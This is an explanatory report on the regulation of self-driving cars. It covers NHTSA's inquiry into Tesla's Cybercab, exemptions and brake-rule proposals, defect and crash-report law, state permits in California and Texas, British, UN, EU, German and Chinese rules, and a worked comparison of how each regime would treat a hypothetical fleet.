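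A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand that it answer 21 questions under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reported that incomplete or untruthful answers could cost Tesla up to $139 million. The questions cover mirrors, rear-view cameras, warning lights, the gear display and the foot brake, according to *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026). They also cover turn signals, which normally cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

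Tesla maintains that the car already complies and needs no exemption. Lambert expects the company to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a vehicle that does all the driving itself. This argument is reasonable for mirrors, which are useless in a car that nobody can drive. It is much weaker for the brakes, because the standard explicitly requires a foot control. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that software could count as the "driver" under many standards, but that the foot-control requirement would need a rule change or an exemption. In June 2026 the agency proposed to remove the requirement for cars without manual controls, which would hardly be necessary if it did not apply to them. Tesla could answer that agencies sometimes change a rule only to clarify it.

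Tesla may also have certified the car with temporary controls attached, which NHTSA has asked about. If it did, Tesla could face a second problem, because federal law restricts companies from disabling required safety equipment after certification.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla met that deadline, but the public version of its answer is a single sentence in which it declares the entire file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA had announced no decision by early December.

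If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla would have to seek an exemption or recall a car that it cannot easily fit with pedals. If the new brake rule takes effect before NHTSA decides, Tesla could certify future Cybercabs under it, but the rule probably would not make the earlier certificates valid. The inquiry concerns the car's equipment, so neither outcome would be evidence of how well it drives.

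### Exemptions and new equipment rules

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to exempt vehicles that do not meet every standard. It has to show that they are at least as safe overall as compliant vehicles, and it can then sell up to 2,500 of them a year, according to WardsAuto. That limit is far too low for Musk's plan to build millions of Tesla Cybercabs.

Zoox self-certified a taxi without manual controls in 2022, before Tesla tried the same approach, and NHTSA investigated. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years, after which Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. NHTSA granted it in July 2026, which cleared the way for Zoox to charge for rides. The exemption caps Zoox's production, a limit Tesla will avoid if its self-certification stands.

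The cap may not matter for long, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards for cars that no person can drive.

| Equipment | Present federal rule | Change for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brake | A foot control | Proposed in June 2026: no pedal, same stopping distances |
| Gear display | Visible to the driver | Proposed in March 2026: no display |
| Windscreen wipers and defrosters | Required | Changes proposed |
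| Mirrors | Required | Rule in preparation |
| Steering wheel | Not required, though other rules refer to one | References may need changing |
| Accelerator pedal | Not required | None needed |

The brake proposal shows how NHTSA can remove a control but keep the safety requirement behind it. Today's test measures stopping distance from the moment a person presses the pedal. For a car without a pedal, the measurement would start when the software sends its braking command, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The braking system would have to be on board, so a company could not rely only on signals from outside the car. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes.

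A car can pass all these tests and still misjudge when to brake. NHTSA is therefore also developing standards for driving behaviour, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would first identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

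American law makes such standards difficult to write because it requires vehicle standards to be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. That is possible for a stopping distance but much harder for a judgement such as whether 17 miles per hour is too fast past double-parked cars outside a school. A fixed set of track tests would be objective, but companies could tune their software to it. The faults behind Waymo's recalls also came from combinations of circumstances that a short list of tests would probably have missed.

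### Defects and crash reports

Until NHTSA has standards for driving behaviour, it controls how automated cars drive mainly through its power to investigate defects. The agency has to find the problem, so a company can put a car on the road without first proving that it drives safely. Anyone can petition for an investigation. In October 2026 NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition's evidence was three links to video footage, and NHTSA listed no crashes.

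A vehicle can be defective even if its average safety record is good. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures", which can mean any number that is not trivial. The court said that what counts as significant depends on how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. No one has to show that the vehicle crashes more often than others. So Waymo could recall thousands of cars for passing school buses even though its injury record was far better than that of human drivers.

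The Standing General Order, part of the same system, is legally a demand for information, which NHTSA issued under its power to investigate. It sets no safety threshold, so a company can comply no matter how many crashes it reports. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they can leave out contacts that cause less than $1,000 of damage if nobody is hurt. The amendment also removed duplicate reports.

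The order needs periodic approval from the White House budget office because it imposes paperwork on companies. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval for another three years. Its first notice, in March, drew fourteen comments. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) gives 25 June as the deadline for comments on the second notice.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered replacing this arrangement. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards for automated driving, override state laws on it and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that a bipartisan draft would have made companies write a safety case for each system and submit it to NHTSA. NHTSA does not currently require safety cases.

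The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Supporters hoped to attach it to a transport law due for renewal by 30 September. In June, the law firm Covington (2026) still considered the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain. Trucks are being dealt with separately because a different House committee handles commercial vehicles, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026).

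A narrower bill from a Bay Area congressman would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). Federal action has more support on this problem than on most others. Morrison, who wants fewer equipment rules, also called the interference unacceptable.

Overriding state law would matter most in California, because the state can do things that NHTSA cannot.

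### California's staged permits

California's DMV issues three permits in turn, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A taxi company then needs the Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry passengers and charge them. The DMV examines the vehicle and how it drives, while the commission focuses on passengers, including how the company would help someone in a car with no driver.

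Drafts of the DMV's 2026 rules required at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Minimums like these can expose a system that is plainly unready, but they provide almost no evidence about crash rates. At the human rate given on Waymo's Hub, 50,000 miles would produce about 0.2 injury crashes. A fleet with five times that rate would still have about a 39% chance of completing the distance without an injury crash.

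The DMV's strongest powers apply after launch. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which solves the problem of having no driver to ticket. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately, as it did to Cruise in 2023, ending Cruise's driverless service in the state.

The freeway order against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower, because it let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV based the order on an "imminent hazard" to the public (Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did not have to show that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers do, or that anyone had been hurt.

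The order also shifted the burden of proof to the company. NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can force a recall, but Waymo now has to convince the DMV that its cars are fit for freeways. Putting the burden on the company is better when it has already tried and failed to fix a hazard. But this arrangement depends heavily on the judgement of one agency. The DMV published no target for Waymo to meet, and it did not publish the order itself for six days.

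### Texas

Texas has required much less of companies. Since 2017 it has allowed driverless cars that can obey traffic laws, carry a recording device and have insurance, and it has barred cities from adding their own rules. This is why the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay away from its schools.

Since 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless services. To get it, a company must declare that its cars meet the conditions and can stop safely if the system fails, and submit a plan for dealing with emergency services. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. The law requires no minimum test mileage and no separate permit to charge fares.

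Tesla's taxis in Austin were driverless, while its Bay Area cars had an employee at the wheel, a difference that reflects state law more than Tesla's software. Texas also requires automated driving systems to comply with federal vehicle standards, so a federal decision against the Cybercab could threaten its position there too.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Before a car can drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is not liable for driving offences arising from how the car drives itself.

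Under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive both safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A company therefore cannot offset frequent traffic offences with a low injury rate. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi services under separate permits before then. Nobody can tell how strict the "careful and competent" standard will be until ministers publish the final principles and apply them to a real system. It could mean a driver who passes the ordinary driving test, or one who hardly ever makes a mistake.

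UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Such a system must not cause a collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance describes in numbers how a competent driver would respond when another car cuts in. This model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 19 metres. The driver then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the system should avoid it too.

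This tests only reactions, as Waymo's NIEON model does, and covers only a few motorway situations, such as a car cutting in or the car ahead braking.

UN negotiators have since drafted a broader global regulation on automated driving, which combines a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring on the road. NHTSA (2026) asked the public for comments on the draft and expected a vote later in the year. Even if the United States votes for it, the regulation will not automatically bind American companies. A country that votes for the regulation has to begin its own process for adopting it, but can end that process by explaining in writing why it cannot adopt it.

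### The European Union, Germany and China

European law requires type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU extended this to fully automated vehicles in 2022. The manufacturer must show that its system is free of unreasonable risk. The authority checks the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and tests the vehicle. As adopted, the regulation limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

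The EU regulation also gives a numerical target, which is rare. It suggests that one death per 10 million hours of operation could be an acceptable rate for launching a service. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is one death every 150 million miles, compared with one every 92 million for American drivers in 2013. At the EU's rate, 1.8 deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in two, too few to show whether their rate is above or below the target. The target is a guide for manufacturers, not a fixed limit, and a company could not confirm by road testing before launch that it meets the target.

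Germany has had a law on Level 4 vehicles since 2021. A federal authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it will drive. The operator must also have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. In most of the United States, companies decide for themselves what remote staff do. Waymo's remote assistance will have to comply with the German rules when the company brings it to Munich.

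In China, cities have led the regulation of self-driving cars. Shenzhen passed the first detailed city law in 2022, and Beijing's took effect in April 2025. Companies typically start with an employee at the wheel, then move to one in the passenger seat, and then to remote supervision. They need approval at each step, and officials look at the mileage and incidents from the previous one. A permit is good evidence that a service has passed local checks, but permits are hard to compare between cities, and one city's permit is not automatically valid in another.

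The national government has focused on vehicles. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for limited roads in Chongqing and Beijing, and it has been drafting mandatory safety requirements for automated driving. The requirements should eventually make approvals more consistent, but they cannot by themselves prepare a city for a hundred taxis stopping at once, as happened in Wuhan.

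### One fleet that repeats one error

These systems can lead to different decisions about the same cars. A hypothetical fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, but its software sometimes misreads temporary traffic lights at roadworks and drives through a red one. Nobody has been hurt this way yet. The fleet meets 5,000 red temporary lights a day and runs one in 10,000, or one every two days. In this example, average drivers run one in 1,000 and careful drivers run one in 100,000.

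| Test | Probable decision |
|---|---|
| No defect shown (US federal law) | A recall, while the cars keep driving |
| Permit with immediate restriction (California) | The fleet stays away from roadworks until the company fixes the fault |
| Company's declaration (Texas) | The fleet keeps driving unless the state finds that it endangers the public |
| As safe as an average driver | Pass |
| As safe as a careful driver (Britain) | Pass on injuries, probable failure on red lights |
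| No unreasonable risk (EU) | The authority reviews the approval and may require a repair |
| Accepted safety case | Depends on the error rate that the company promised |

The fleet easily meets the standard of being safer than the average driver, since it has fewer injuries and runs red lights a tenth as often. Companies and journalists often use this standard, but none of these legal systems makes it the main test. The American exemption test comes closest, though it compares vehicles rather than drivers. A fleet that is safer than human drivers may therefore still not satisfy any regulator.

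American federal law would be stricter than its reputation suggests. The fleet would run about 180 red lights a year because of one software fault, and the 1975 court decision gives NHTSA good grounds to call that fault a defect. The company could reply that human drivers do worse, but the court compared parts with similar parts, not with drivers. Federal law is lenient mainly about timing. The company could launch without telling anyone how its cars handle temporary lights, and could keep them on the road during the investigation.

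The safety-case approach has the opposite weakness, because the test is only as strict as the company's promise. If the company promised no more than one error in 100,000 lights, its argument has failed and it should restrict the cars, but if it promised one in 5,000, the same record meets the target. A regulator that accepts safety cases therefore also has to decide which promises are good enough.

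For overall crash rates, the choice between an average-driver and a careful-driver standard matters most when a fleet is only slightly better than people. Goodall estimates that sober, attentive and cautious drivers crash a third less often than average. A fleet with 20% fewer crashes than average would therefore meet only the average-driver standard, while Waymo, with 82% fewer injury crashes on surface streets, would meet both. If careful drivers also had a third fewer deaths per mile, a fleet would have to drive about 410 million miles without a death to show that it met the careful-driver standard, compared with 275 million for the average-driver standard.

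### Mileage and approval in advance

Regulators cannot apply either comparison without knowing how far the cars have driven. This is the best argument for the IIHS proposal that companies report their mileage each month. NHTSA rejected the proposal in May 2026, saying that it collects crash reports to find defects, but it is also deciding which equipment rules to remove and how many exempt cars to allow.

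NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which companies would have accepted reporting duties and outside assessment in exchange for possible exemptions. It withdrew the programme in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Carmakers had objected that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of taking part. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, wanted the programme to be compulsory, arguing that unproven technology should not be on public roads. Both objections reflect the same flaw, which is that a voluntary programme attracts the companies with the least to hide, and even they may stay out if they can launch without it.

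Requiring full approval in advance also has problems. Regulators have no agreed test of whether a system is ready, and companies change their software so often that a slow approval could hold up safety fixes. If a fleet of Waymo's size, driving 17 million miles a month, prevents crashes at the rate reported on Waymo's Hub, delaying it by a month would mean about 53 more injury crashes. But when a new company seeks approval for its first launch, the regulator does not know whether its cars will be as safe as Waymo's or more dangerous than human drivers.

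A staged permit is a reasonable compromise. A regulator could let a new company start with 100 driverless cars and require it to report its miles and crashes. At Waymo's 190 miles per car per day, the fleet would cover 5 million miles in about nine months. Human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance at the Hub's rate, and a fleet that was 80% safer would have about four, a difference large enough to be convincing. The regulator could then raise the limit. To catch a fault like the one with temporary traffic lights, the regulator would also need to know how many of those lights the cars had encountered, and none of the American rules requires companies to report that.
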